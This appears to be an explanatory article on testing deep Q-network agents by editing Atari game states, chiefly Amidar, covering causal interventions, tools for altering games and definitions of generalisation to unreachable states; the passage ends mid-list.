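# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents by altering the game: interventions, counterfactuals and their limits

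## Deep Q-networks, Amidar and the idea of an intervention

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network plays a game many times, and a training procedure adjusts it to favour actions that bring more reward. The trained network consists of well over a million numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it moves left at one moment and right at the next. Researchers who want to know what such a network has learned therefore often change the game and watch how it plays the altered version.

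*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case from Amidar, an early-1980s maze game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns reward the first time it covers each segment. A trained agent did well from the usual start. The researchers then started the same agent in the same position with one segment already marked as covered, which left it slightly less to do and made the board no more dangerous. Its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

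The agents in this line of work were competent players. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) look back on an explainable AI project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They chose Amidar after a week of playing games from the same period and rating each for difficulty and strategic interest. Their agent usually finished all or most of the first level, and it scored about as well as a human player on the unaltered board.

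### How a deep Q-network picks an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent is in some state *s* at each time step and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. This is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a rule giving the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, maps states to actions, and training aims to find one that maximizes reward over time.

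One way to get a good policy is to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. This quantity is the Q-value, which Witty and colleagues write as

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}) \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a\right]$$

The Q-value of action *a* in state *s* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects if it takes *a* in *s* and follows policy π from then on. The symbol 𝔼 means that this sum is averaged over chance events in the game. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99. If going left brings one point on the next step and nothing afterwards, its Q-value is 0.99. If going right brings one point on the fifth step and another on the tenth, its Q-value is 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.86, so going right is the better move.

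In a small game, Q-values can be stored in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, but an Atari game has far too many states for that. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the Q-values from the screen. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its estimate for an action closer to the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action, which the network also estimates. The agent sometimes acts at random during training so that it tries moves it would otherwise never make. Because a Q-value predicts future reward, a researcher can check it by letting the agent play on and counting the reward it collects.

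The network receives pictures of the game, not its internal variables, such as the position of each enemy. An Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels with a palette of 128 colours, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the DQN, reduces it to a greyscale image of 84 by 84. A single image cannot show which way an enemy is heading, so the input consists of the four most recent images, or 28,224 brightness values in all.

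In the standard set-up, the agent chooses an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats it for all four. The emulator then merges the last two frames by keeping the brighter value of each pixel. This matters in a game like Amidar because the old console drew only some of the moving figures on any one frame, so an enemy can be missing from a single image. At 60 frames a second, the stack covers about a quarter of a second of play.

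From there the computation runs in one direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the layers of the standard network. The first three are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern wherever it appears. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, the second 64 of 4 by 4, and the third 64 of 3 by 3. A layer of 512 units combines their output, and a final layer produces one number for each available action. The agent then takes the action with the highest number. A DQN scores all the actions in one pass, whereas earlier designs took the action as an input along with the state and needed a separate pass for each one.

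Witty and colleagues used a version of this network with three later improvements to its architecture and training, and trained it for about 50 million actions. The input and the rule for choosing an action were the same.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform that Marc Bellemare and colleagues published in 2013. It connects a learning program to Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The agent sends a joystick action, Stella advances the game, and the platform returns the new screen, the change in score and a signal if the game has ended.

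The benchmark is old and, measured by scores, close to exhausted, since agents passed human scores on many of its games years ago. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, accepts that higher scores are now hard to achieve but argues for keeping the benchmark to study how and why agents behave as they do. It has around 60 games, which are varied and well known to researchers. Professional designers made them for people to enjoy, so researchers could not have biased them, even by accident, towards a favoured method.

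*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) still describes the Atari platform as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. *AtariBench* (2026) uses 20 of its games to test vision-language models, which take in images and text. But the games are hard to alter, because the platform runs the original cartridges as closed binary code with no labelled variable for "enemy" or "segment".

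### The rules of Amidar

In the original manual, Parker Brothers' *AMIDAR*, the player is a gorilla who colours in a maze while warriors patrol it. The gorilla starts at the right-hand side. Tracing a line colours it, and tracing all four sides of a box fills the box. The first round has five warriors, all faster than the gorilla, and one patrols only the outer edge. The player has three lives and loses one in each collision with a warrior. Pressing the joystick button lets the player pass through the warriors for a moment, up to four times per life.

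The version that Witty and colleagues built for their experiments keeps the parts that matter for testing an agent:

- The board has 88 line segments, each either filled or unfilled, and the player's objective is to fill them all.
- The agent earns reward for a segment only the first time it covers it.
- Five enemies move at constant speed along fixed tracks, and contact with any of them ends the episode.
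- Every game begins from the same position, and nothing in it is random.

The agent's reward is also cruder than the score on the screen. Under the manual's rules, a horizontal line is worth one to six points, a vertical line one, and a completed box fifty. In training, any rise in the score counts as a reward of 1. Castro points out that this common practice gives the agent the same signal for a gain of 1 as for a gain of 1,000. An Amidar agent therefore has no reason to prefer a move that closes a box over one that covers a single short line, unless closing the box leads to more reward later.

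Many explanations of Amidar play mention the enemies, so it matters how they move. According to the manual, warriors always turn the nearest corner they meet, which would make their movement a response to the layout of the maze. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), who rebuilt the game for research in *TOYBOX*, concluded from watching it that the enemies run in fixed loops, probably read from a stored table. Witty and colleagues built their enemies the same way, with a table indexed by time. At step 300, for example, each enemy stands where it stood at step 300 of every earlier game, whatever the player has been doing.

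Because of this and the fixed start, an agent that always takes its highest-valued action will play the same game every time, move for move. Researchers often add randomness to Atari games for this reason, for example by making the agent wait a random number of steps at the start or by occasionally repeating its actions. Without this randomness, a high score doesn't show whether the agent has learned to look for unfilled segments and avoid enemies or has learned one long route that happens to be safe.

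### Watching, intervening and asking about one move

Druce and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes headed straight towards an enemy and turned into a side street at the last moment, which looked like dodging. A researcher can do three things with such a turn, and they give different kinds of evidence.

A researcher can watch many recorded games and may find that the agent turns away nearly every time an enemy is close ahead. In probability notation, P(turn | enemy ahead), the chance of a turn given that an enemy is ahead, is high. But in a game this regular, the enemy's position, the time on the clock, the player's position and the segments it has filled always vary together. Any of these could prompt the turn, and more recordings of the same kind would not show which one does.

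The researcher can also intervene, which Druce and colleagues define as changing one aspect of the environment directly while holding everything else constant. In this case, the researcher deletes the enemy, leaves the player, the clock and the filled segments as they were, and lets the agent play. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, writes the probability of a turn after this intervention as P(turn | do(no enemy)). The *do* means that someone has removed the enemy from outside, overriding whatever would normally have decided its position. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argues that no amount of passive observation can supply this probability by itself. His example is a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop can't work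 this out from past sales at high prices, because the circumstances that pushed the price up then may also have changed what customers did.

The effect of an intervention depends on which part of the system it changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes the system as a chain in which the game state produces the pixels, the network turns the pixels into numbers, and the numbers determine the action. Painting over an enemy on the screen changes the pixels but leaves the enemy in the game, where it can still end the episode. Deleting the enemy from the game state also changes the pixels, because the game then draws the new screen by its normal rules. Witty and colleagues' prefilled segment was a change to the game state too, although no sequence of moves from the normal start could reach the resulting state.

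Finally, the researcher can ask about one particular move, such as whether the agent, which turned west at this junction in this game, would have carried straight on had the enemy not been there. Pearl ranks such counterfactual questions above interventional ones because a model that can answer them can also answer interventional questions, while the reverse does not hold. His notation is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been *y* had the condition been *x*, given that the condition was in fact *x′* and the outcome *y′*. In the Amidar case, *x′* is the enemy's presence, *y′* the turn west, *x* the enemy's absence and *y* carrying straight on. An average over many interventions does not answer the question, because deleting enemies might change the agent's course at most junctions but not at this one.

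In medicine, a counterfactual cannot be tested directly, because nobody can take a treated patient back in time and withhold the drug. But with Tosch and colleagues' game software, a researcher can pause play at any frame, export the state, edit it and resume from the edited version. The researcher can therefore return to the same junction and remove the enemy.

Even so, "had the enemy not been there" is ambiguous. If the enemy had been missing from the first step, the agent might have taken another route and never reached this junction. If the enemy disappears only now, the three older images in the network's input still show it, unless the researcher redraws them too. The researcher has to choose which of these situations to ask about, and the network may respond differently to each.

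Experiments like these raise two questions. The first is what an agent's response to an altered game shows about what it learned in training. If its play collapses after one segment is prefilled, for instance, does that mean it memorised a route, or something narrower? The second is whether the response explains the agent's choices in the ordinary game. When Druce and colleagues asked why their agent had made a move, they wanted to know under what natural variations of the circumstances it would have chosen differently. The altered game supplies a variation and a response to it, but the agent made its original choice in the ordinary game and may never have met anything like the altered one.

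## How researchers alter a game state

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an Amidar agent would still turn at a junction if there were no enemies on the board. The researcher pauses the game there and exports its state as a list of named values. After changing one value, the researcher loads the list back, the game redraws the screen, and the agent takes over again while a program records what it does. In pseudocode:

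```
game.pause()
original = game.export_state()

edited = copy(original)
edited["enemies"] = []                  # the only change

for start in [original, edited]:
    game.load_state(start)
    screens = redraw_last_four(start)   # the network's input
    repeat until the episode or the time limit ends:
        action = agent.highest_valued_action(screens)
        screens, reward = game.step(action)
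        record(action, reward, game.player_position())
```

The loop runs twice so that the edited run can be compared with an unedited one. Both runs start from the same frame, so if they diverge, the missing enemies are the reason. The unedited run also helps check the software, because in a game without randomness it should continue exactly as if nobody had paused it. If the agent or the game involves chance, one pair of runs is not enough. Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, so Tosch and colleagues ran each test condition 30 times.

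Their software, Toybox, keeps two records of a game. The configuration holds values that the game normally sets once, at the start, and the state holds values that can change from frame to frame. If a value changes during play, the configuration holds its starting value and the state holds its current one, according to Toybox's guide for programmers, *Developing New Games*. In a published code example, Tosch and colleagues empty the configuration's list of enemies, add five new ones that chase the player, and start a new game, so the old enemies are absent from the first step. Emptying the list in the state, as in the pseudocode above, removes them only from the junction onwards.

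### Removing an object or shifting a value

Witty and colleagues divide edits into two classes. An existential edit adds or removes an object, such as an enemy or a line segment. A parameterised edit changes a value of an existing object, for example by moving an enemy ten steps along its path or marking a segment as filled.

Removing an enemy gives a single comparison, but a parameterised edit can vary in size, so a researcher can see whether play gets worse gradually or collapses at the smallest change. Tosch and colleagues, for instance, launched the ball in Breakout at 72 different angles, 5 degrees apart. Witty and colleagues kept their edits small and advise matching the kind and size of an edit to the variation an agent is likely to meet in use.

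They also argue for changing one component at a time. A person can easily put an agent in an unfamiliar position by playing for a while and then handing over the controls, but the player, the enemies and the filled segments will then all differ from what the agent is used to. If the agent plays badly, nobody can tell which difference was responsible.

A researcher can also change the game's rules, for example by replacing Amidar's enemies with ones that chase the player. The same state then leads to different next states, and the best action may differ too. Witty and colleagues treat this as transfer to a new task. After a small edit to the state, the agent can return to situations it knows from training, but after a rule change it may never do so.

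### Why the original games are hard to edit

The Arcade Learning Environment offers two views of a running game, the screen and the console's memory. *Atari 2600 Specifications* lists 128 bytes of memory, with another 128 or 256 in some cartridges. The emulator exports the console's 128 bytes as 1,024 unlabeled bits. Amidar's 88 segments would fit into 11 bytes if the programmers used one bit for each, but the export doesn't show whether they did or which bytes hold the segments.

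This memory doesn't hold the whole game, because the program and its fixed tables are on the cartridge. In 2018 Tosch and colleagues wanted to test some popular claims about how agents play Breakout. They concluded that using the original game would take a lot of work to find out what each memory location does, so they rewrote the game instead. Another group later did the work of identifying memory locations. The newest tool is another rewrite, made for graphics processors.

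### Rewritten games: Intervenidar and Toybox

Witty and colleagues wrote Intervenidar, which simulates only Amidar, for their 2018 experiments. Without changing the source code, a user can fill any segments at any time step, change the number and position of segments, put the player or an enemy anywhere, and choose how the enemies move. Toybox applies the same idea to Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. It uses the standard programming interface for Atari agents, so the usual training programs run on it with little adjustment.

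Tosch and colleagues give three reasons why such a copy cannot be exact: the originals' source code is unavailable, the written descriptions are informal and sometimes wrong (the Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that does not exist), and no known method can reliably work out a complicated program from its output. In their first paper, they settled for games that a person could hardly tell from the originals. By 2019 they no longer considered human judgement sufficient, so they compared how well agents learned. For each game, they used each of three training methods to train ten agents on the original and ten on the copy, then checked whether the agents ranked in roughly the same order. The rankings did roughly match, although the scores in Space Invaders were not comparable because Toybox has only the first level.

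This is a fairly weak test of fidelity, because an agent trained on the original might still play differently in the copy even though the same training methods do about equally well on both. That doesn't matter much for most experiments, since the researcher trains the agent in the copy and then compares edited and unedited versions of that copy. It would matter to someone explaining an agent trained on the original.

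The main drawback is that someone has to program each game by hand. The resulting games run fast enough. On a laptop, Toybox's version of Amidar ran at about 250,000 frames a second, compared with 61,000 for the emulated original. The standard Python interface makes both much slower, at about 6,000 and 3,000 frames a second respectively.

### Edits to the emulator's memory: HackAtari

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original game running and overwrites parts of the console's memory during play. It builds on earlier projects that worked out which memory cells correspond to which objects on the screen. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing zero into all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars drive in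 columns.

Some edits are made once, when a game starts, but others have to run at every step because the game's code keeps updating the same cells. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. At each step, the editing program reads the cell for the ball's horizontal speed. If the ball is heading towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

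HackAtari keeps the original game except for the parts the researcher changes. This gives it a practical advantage over the rewrites, because it can test agents that other people trained on the standard benchmark. Blüml and colleagues took most of their agents from public repositories. The edits add almost no running time. The collection has grown from 50 variations on 16 games in 2024 to more than 224 on over 33 games in 2025.

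The method can change only what the game keeps in memory. The ladders that the player climbs in Kangaroo are fixed in the cartridge, so HackAtari cannot move them. The three variations that Blüml and colleagues list for Amidar turn the enemies into pigs, turn the player into a paint roller and give the player unlimited lives, but none removes an enemy or fills a segment.

### Source-level rewrites for graphics processors: JAXtari

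Delfosse and colleagues returned to rewriting in 2026 with JAXtari, which covers 45 games. They wrote it in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs to run on graphics processors. This lets thousands of copies of a game run in parallel on the graphics processor used to train the agent.

Researchers can edit a game in JAXtari in two ways, and the paper illustrates both by removing the monkeys that attack the player in Kangaroo. An internal modification changes the game before it is compiled, in this case by replacing the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing. A post-step modification leaves the game's rules alone and clears the monkeys from the state after every step. The internal version runs faster, while the post-step version is convenient for changes such as moving an object. JAXtari also lets researchers change things that HackAtari cannot, including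 Kangaroo's ladders.

The developers wanted each game to be about as hard to learn as the original and to reward the same strategies, but not to be an exact copy. To check this, a language model writes a specification from the manuals and documentation, and a second one compares the code against it. People then play both versions side by side to settle doubtful points, and the developers compare the learning curves of agents trained on each. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes, the second model flagged an undocumented rule: reversing a floe's direction normally removes a block from the igloo, but not once the igloo is complete. A person confirmed the rule in the original game.

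Small differences in timing, collisions and random numbers may remain. Delfosse and colleagues warn that such details are enough to stop an agent trained in one simulator from playing properly in another, so JAXtari is less suitable than HackAtari for examining an existing Atari agent. However, a new agent that learns from the screen in JAXtari completes 100 million training steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor, which makes it feasible to repeat a test over many agents and edits.

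Each game again has to be rewritten, and the 45 done so far are fewer than the 57 that studies typically use. Amidar is among the 45, but it has no ready-made modifications yet, so a researcher would have to write the enemy deletion from scratch. For Amidar, the tools from 2018 and 2019 still offer the most.

### Changing the state or changing the picture

All these tools can change the game itself. Many studies of neural networks change only the picture, for example by blurring a patch of the screen or painting over an object with the background colour. The causal chain that Atrey and colleagues describe, drawn here in simplified form, shows where each kind of edit enters:

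```
game state  --F-->  pixels  -->  network output  -->  action
    ^                 ^
state edit        pixel edit
```

F is the part of the game that draws the screen. After a pixel edit, the image no longer depends only on the game state, so it may be one that F would never draw from any state. The network was not trained on such images, and its output for them may not mean much. A state edit changes the game state before F draws the screen and leaves F unchanged, so the new screen is at least a correct picture of some game state.

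Some edits fit neither of these arrows. A JAXtari user who replaces the picture of a coconut with one of a fireball changes F, without editing the state or the finished image.

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by whether they alter pixels, game state or semantic concepts. Semantic concepts are features that a person would use to describe the scene, such as a gap in the bricks.

A distortion changes the pixels without changing the game state or any concept. One example is adversarial noise, a pattern computed to change a network's output but too faint for a person to notice.

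A semantics-preserving intervention changes the pixels and the game state but keeps the concept of interest. For example, mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout moves a tunnel from the left side to the right. An agent that had learned to aim at tunnels should still aim at it.

A fat-hand intervention is meant to change one thing but also alters other relevant things. The term comes from the causal modelling literature. In Amidar, for example, a researcher might teleport the player farther from an enemy, but this also changes which segments are within reach, which directions are open and how far away the other four enemies are.

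The same edit can belong to different classes depending on the research question. Mirroring the bricks preserves the concept "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the left", so it would be a poor way to study an agent that favours one side. Removing an enemy changes the pixels, the state and a concept, which fits the pattern of a fat-hand intervention in the scheme of Atrey and colleagues. But a researcher who is testing whether enemies matter intends to change that concept. It makes more sense to call an edit fat-hand only when it disturbs something the researcher meant to hold constant.

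### How an edit can go wrong

If a researcher moves an Amidar enemy next to the player, the game puts the enemy at the next position in a lookup table on the following frame. Tosch and colleagues describe this as teleporting back. HackAtari's developers ran into the same problem in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the opponent's paddle position appears in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but the program ignores a new value in cell 50 and overwrites it at the next step.

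Neither edit is an intervention in Pearl's sense, because it does not override the normal cause, which takes over again one frame later. The researcher can repeat the edit at every step or change the cause instead. For an Amidar enemy, changing the cause means changing its place in the table, so that it continues along its usual track from a different point. Witty and colleagues get this effect by shifting an enemy along its own path. Tosch and colleagues replaced the table with rules that work from the enemy's current position, but this also changes how the enemies move, so a lower score could come from the new movement rather than the new position. Deleting the enemy avoids the problem.

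The network's input also includes recent frames, which causes a different kind of error. If the researcher deletes the enemy and redraws only the current screen, the three older images in the stack still show it. Each action replaces the oldest image with a new one, so the agent's first three choices are based on a mixture of images from before and after the edit. This lasts only a fifth of a second, but it affects the move the researcher wanted to study.

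Filling the stack with four copies of the edited screen removes the enemy but makes everything else look stationary. A better method is to save the last few states as well as the current one, delete the enemy from each and redraw them all. The `redraw_last_four` line in the pseudocode represents this step. Witty and colleagues did not need this step because they made all their changes to the board before play began.

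The hardest problem to remove is the fat hand, where one edit changes several things at once, because objects in a game often have several roles. The monkeys in Kangaroo are dangerous, but the player also earns points for punching them, so deleting them removes both a threat and a source of reward. One of HackAtari's variations on Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks, replaces two banks with police cars and also changes the reward for a robbery. If an agent does worse there, the cause could be the extra police, the missing banks or the new rewards, and the researcher would need further runs that change each of these separately. Where editing the state cannot separate an object's roles, as with the monkeys, the next step is to edit the rules, for example by leaving the monkeys in place but making them harmless.

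## States the agent could not have reached

An edited game state may be one the agent could have met in an ordinary game, or one that no sequence of joystick moves can produce. Witty and colleagues built their 2018 study on this difference, sorting a game's states into three groups by how an agent could reach them.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Let π be the trained agent's policy, Π the set of all possible policies, and α a small positive probability.

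- **On-policy states** are those that the agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows π from the normal start.
- **Off-policy states** are those that some policy in Π encounters with probability greater than α, but π does not.
- **Unreachable states** are all the rest. No policy in Π encounters them with probability greater than α.

If S is the set of all game states and S_reachable combines the on-policy and off-policy groups, then

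$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}}, \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

The threshold α keeps states that the agent reaches only by rare chance out of the on-policy group. It makes no difference in a version of Amidar without randomness, where the agent meets a given state in every game or in none. In a game with a lot of chance, each exact state may be so rare that whether it counts as on-policy depends heavily on α. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) use no threshold and call a state reachable if some policy has any chance of encountering it during training.

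The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Only states to which T applies belong to S, the set of game states. A claim that an agent generalises well in Amidar therefore requires a T that covers the positions of the player and the enemies. The same claim about all Atari games would require a T that also covers the paddle in Breakout.

### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

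Witty and colleagues define one capability for each group of states. Here v_π(s) is the reward that the agent collects from state *s* onward, v̂(s) is the network's estimate of that reward, and v\*(s) is the reward that the best possible policy would collect. The corresponding q-values are the same quantities when the first action is *a*. The tolerances δ and β are small positive numbers.

Repetition requires, for every on-policy state,

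$$|\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

Interpolation requires, for every off-policy state and every action,

$$|\hat{q}(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$$

Extrapolation requires the same two inequalities for every unreachable state and every action.

The two inequalities require the agent to predict its own future reward accurately and to do nearly as well as possible. Repetition covers only the states that the agent's own play brings about, which is all that an ordinary benchmark score measures. Interpolation and extrapolation also check actions the agent would not choose. If both inequalities hold for every action in a state, the agent's chosen action leaves it at most β + 2δ short of the best possible reward. Researchers cannot check every state and usually don't know the best possible reward,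 so in practice they sample some states and compare agents with one another.

### A gridworld and a lookup table

Witty and colleagues illustrate the partition with a gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves between squares. Their agent starts from a fixed square and has three moves: right, right and up, and right and down. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal. Every move takes it one column to the right, so it can never visit the squares directly above and below the start, or those in the shadow of a wall. A small version looks like this:

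```
x x o o o o o        S  start      *  on-policy
x o * * o o o        G  goal       o  off-policy
S * o # * * G        #  wall       x  unreachable
x o o # x o o
x x o # x x o
```

Suppose the agent keeps its Q-values in a table with one entry for each square and move, and all the entries start at 0. It tries every move in every square it can reach, often enough for those entries to settle on the right values. It then passes the tests of repetition and interpolation, however small the tolerances. The entries for the squares marked x are still 0, because the agent has no experience that could change them.

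From the top left corner, the goal is six moves away, so with a discount rate of 0.99 the position is worth 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. The table has 0 for every move there, which fails the accuracy condition. If the agent breaks ties by going right, it arrives at a familiar square after two moves and reaches the goal anyway. From the bottom left corner, the same rule takes it along the bottom row to the wall. It could have reached the goal from this corner too, but only by moving up from the first step.

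Witty and colleagues argue that most observers would not say this agent generalises, because a table cannot transfer what it learns about one square to another. Extrapolation is the only one of their three definitions that fits this judgement. Weltevrede and colleagues similarly point out that, under their own definition, an agent that memorised every reachable state would appear to generalise perfectly to all of them.

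The argument is weaker for a game the size of Amidar, where no agent could visit every reachable state. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a program called the Brute, which is very close to a lookup table. It stores the histories of moves and screens it has seen and replays the best one, with an occasional random move. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for a DQN. When the experimenters made the game repeat the player's previous action instead of taking the new one a quarter of the time, the Brute's score fell to 308 and the DQN's to 3,123. Off-policy states were therefore enough to show that the Brute relied on memorised moves.

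Unreachable states still have a practical advantage, because an agent trained only in the unmodified game cannot have visited them. It may have visited an off-policy state while exploring at random during training, and a tester who bought the agent may have no record of that training.

### Making off-policy states without altering the game

The usual way to produce an off-policy state is to let someone else play for a while and then give the agent control. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced human starts, which used 100 starting points for each of 49 Atari games, taken from random moments in a professional's play. The evaluation counted only what the agent scored after taking over. On a scale where random play is 0 and the professional is 100, a DQN scored 44 in Amidar from near-normal starts and 8 from human starts. Raw scores from different starting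 points are harder to compare because, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong but not if it takes over late.

Witty and colleagues created their own human starts by having four people play 30 games each. They chose 75 recordings longer than 1,000 steps and took from each the state at every hundredth step up to step 900.

Another trained agent can play the opening instead of a person, which Witty and colleagues call an agent swap. This is cheaper than finding human players, but it works only if the other agent plays differently from the one being tested. Witty and colleagues used agents with different networks or training and expected their policies to differ enough.

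Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tried this on a larger scale with 160 agents controlling simulated robots. Each agent took over from others partway through a run. To avoid blaming an agent for a hopeless position, they used only "controllable" states, which lie on a high-reward run with enough time left to continue. On a humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy directly, failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of takeovers from other PPO agents. A plot of the humanoid states showed almost no overlap between agents, even ones trained by the same method, so the takeovers did put them in unfamiliar positions. Failures were much rarer on a four-legged robot, which is easier to keep upright.

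A third method uses only the agent itself, which plays normally for some number of steps and then takes *k* random actions, with *k* set to 10 or 20 in the Amidar study. The random actions may end the episode, or cancel out and leave the player close to where it was. A milder variation makes the agent wait at the start. The usual version of this wait gives only 30 possible starting states, according to *First return, then explore* (2020), so an agent could still memorise a route from each.

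Like handing over the controls, all these methods tend to change several things at once, and a larger sample of games would not separate those changes. An edit can fill one segment and leave the player and the enemies exactly where they were. But the resulting state is usually unreachable, because in normal play the segment could not have changed by itself.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

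Filling in a segment on the screen can produce a state the agent could never reach, even though, as Druce and colleagues point out, filled segments occur naturally during play. The player fills a segment by moving along it, and the enemies move in the meantime, so a filled segment can never appear with the player and the enemies still in their opening positions. A segment far from the start also can't be the only filled one at any point in the game, because the player would have filled others on the way. The network may have seen every part of the edited screen many times, but never in this combination.

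A board with no enemies is unreachable because nothing the player does in ordinary Amidar can remove them. Whether it counts as a game state depends on the software. A rewritten version of the game that can run without enemies has a transition function that covers such a board, but the original cartridge may have no way to represent it.

The two edits also differ in whether the agent can get back to familiar states. If the filled segment is on the agent's usual route and the agent still moves along it, the board is then the same as in any other game, apart from the score. A deleted enemy never comes back, so every later state in that game is unreachable too.

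A screen of random pixels does not represent any arrangement of player, enemies and segments, and the transition function does not define a next state for it. It is outside S, so the definition of extrapolation does not cover it, and Witty and colleagues would not expect an agent to play well from it.

Changing the enemies' rules changes T itself, so it defines a different game. *The Principle Of Unchanged Optimality In Reinforcement Learning Generalization* gives a reason to keep such tests separate from state edits. It proposes that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal across all its training and test tasks. State edits meet this condition if the screen shows everything relevant, because the same rules apply to every state in S. But if the enemies look the same as before and now chase the player, the best action after the same four images might be to wait in one version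 and run in the other. In that case, no policy that sees only the images can be optimal in both. If the chasing enemies had their own colour, one policy could handle both versions.

### Whether unreachable states are a fair test of competence

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should have to play well in positions that its training never required it to handle.

An agent with one task and one starting point can earn the highest possible reward by choosing well in the states its best policy visits. Once it has found that policy, learning about other states is wasted effort and may use up network capacity. Weltevrede and colleagues give this reasoning but reject it for agents that will have to play new levels.

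*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a case in which ignoring information is harmless. An agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can forget the signal, because its position tells it which goal to choose. It makes no mistakes on those paths and has less to remember, which can help when memory, computing power or data are limited. Similarly, an Amidar agent's training reward never depends on how it would respond to a segment that was filled before the game began, so training does not push its estimates for that situation towards the right values.

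The best reply is that an agent can leave its usual path without anyone editing its position. Suau and colleagues put a patch of ice in the maze that made the agent slide from one path to the other. PPO agents then went to the wrong goal, although an agent could have reached all the same positions in the original maze. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, which it distinguishes from a failure to adapt to new rewards, images or rules. A DQN trained on a large store of its past play did equally well with and without the ice, so its flexibility did not hurt its performance in the ordinary maze. With a store one-tenth the size, it too did worse on the ice.

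These were off-policy states, but there is also some evidence about unreachable ones. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 layouts of a four-room maze and tested them on 200 others with different doorways and goals. No policy could reach the test layouts from the training layouts. Some agents began each training episode with a period of exploration, so they learned to reach the goal from many positions they would not otherwise have visited. Both DQN and PPO agents did better on the new layouts after this training, even though the extra practice was irrelevant to the original 200.

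Witty and colleagues want to test agents on states that differ only slightly from familiar ones and that an agent should be able to handle. They compare this to a self-driving car that has trained on typical roads and then drives on a newly paved one. This limits what is expected of the agent, but someone still has to decide which differences count as slight. Lan and colleagues use successful runs to show that a position is playable, and Blüml and colleagues prefer changes that people can easily handle.

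How much the two sides disagree depends on the claim being made about the agent. The claim that the agent scores well from the normal start concerns only on-policy states, so a collapse on an edited board does not count against that claim. The claim that the agent avoids enemies and looks for unfilled segments describes a general rule, which should still apply when one segment is already filled. Druce and colleagues wanted to explain their agent's moves by rules like this, but concluded that it had only memorised good choices for particular states. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because that is in the script, but has no idea what the character would do in any other situation.

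## What happened when Amidar was altered

The agent that lost most of its reward when one segment was prefilled was the opening example from a larger experiment. In 2018 Witty and colleagues trained a set of Amidar agents, altered the board in five ways, and compared the reward each agent collected with the reward its network had predicted. They published a journal version in *Applied AI Letters* in November 2021, and again concluded in its abstract that the networks make poor decisions in states only slightly different from familiar ones.

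### The agent and the five edits

The main agent, which served as the baseline, was a DQN with three improvements that were current at the time.

During training, a plain DQN estimates the value of the next state by taking the highest of its estimates for the actions available there. The highest of several uncertain estimates is more likely to be too high than too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* found that DQNs sometimes overestimate substantially, even in Atari games without randomness. Double Q-learning addresses this by using one copy of the network to choose the next action and another copy, with older weights, to estimate its value.

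The dueling architecture splits the end of the network into two branches. One estimates how good the current state is, and the other estimates how much better or worse than average each action would be. The network combines the two estimates to get its Q-values. Prioritised replay changes how a DQN samples its stored past moves during training. It favours moves whose outcome the network predicted badly, rather than sampling evenly.

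In each test, Witty and colleagues did one of the following before play began:

- removed between one and four of the five enemies, chosen at random;
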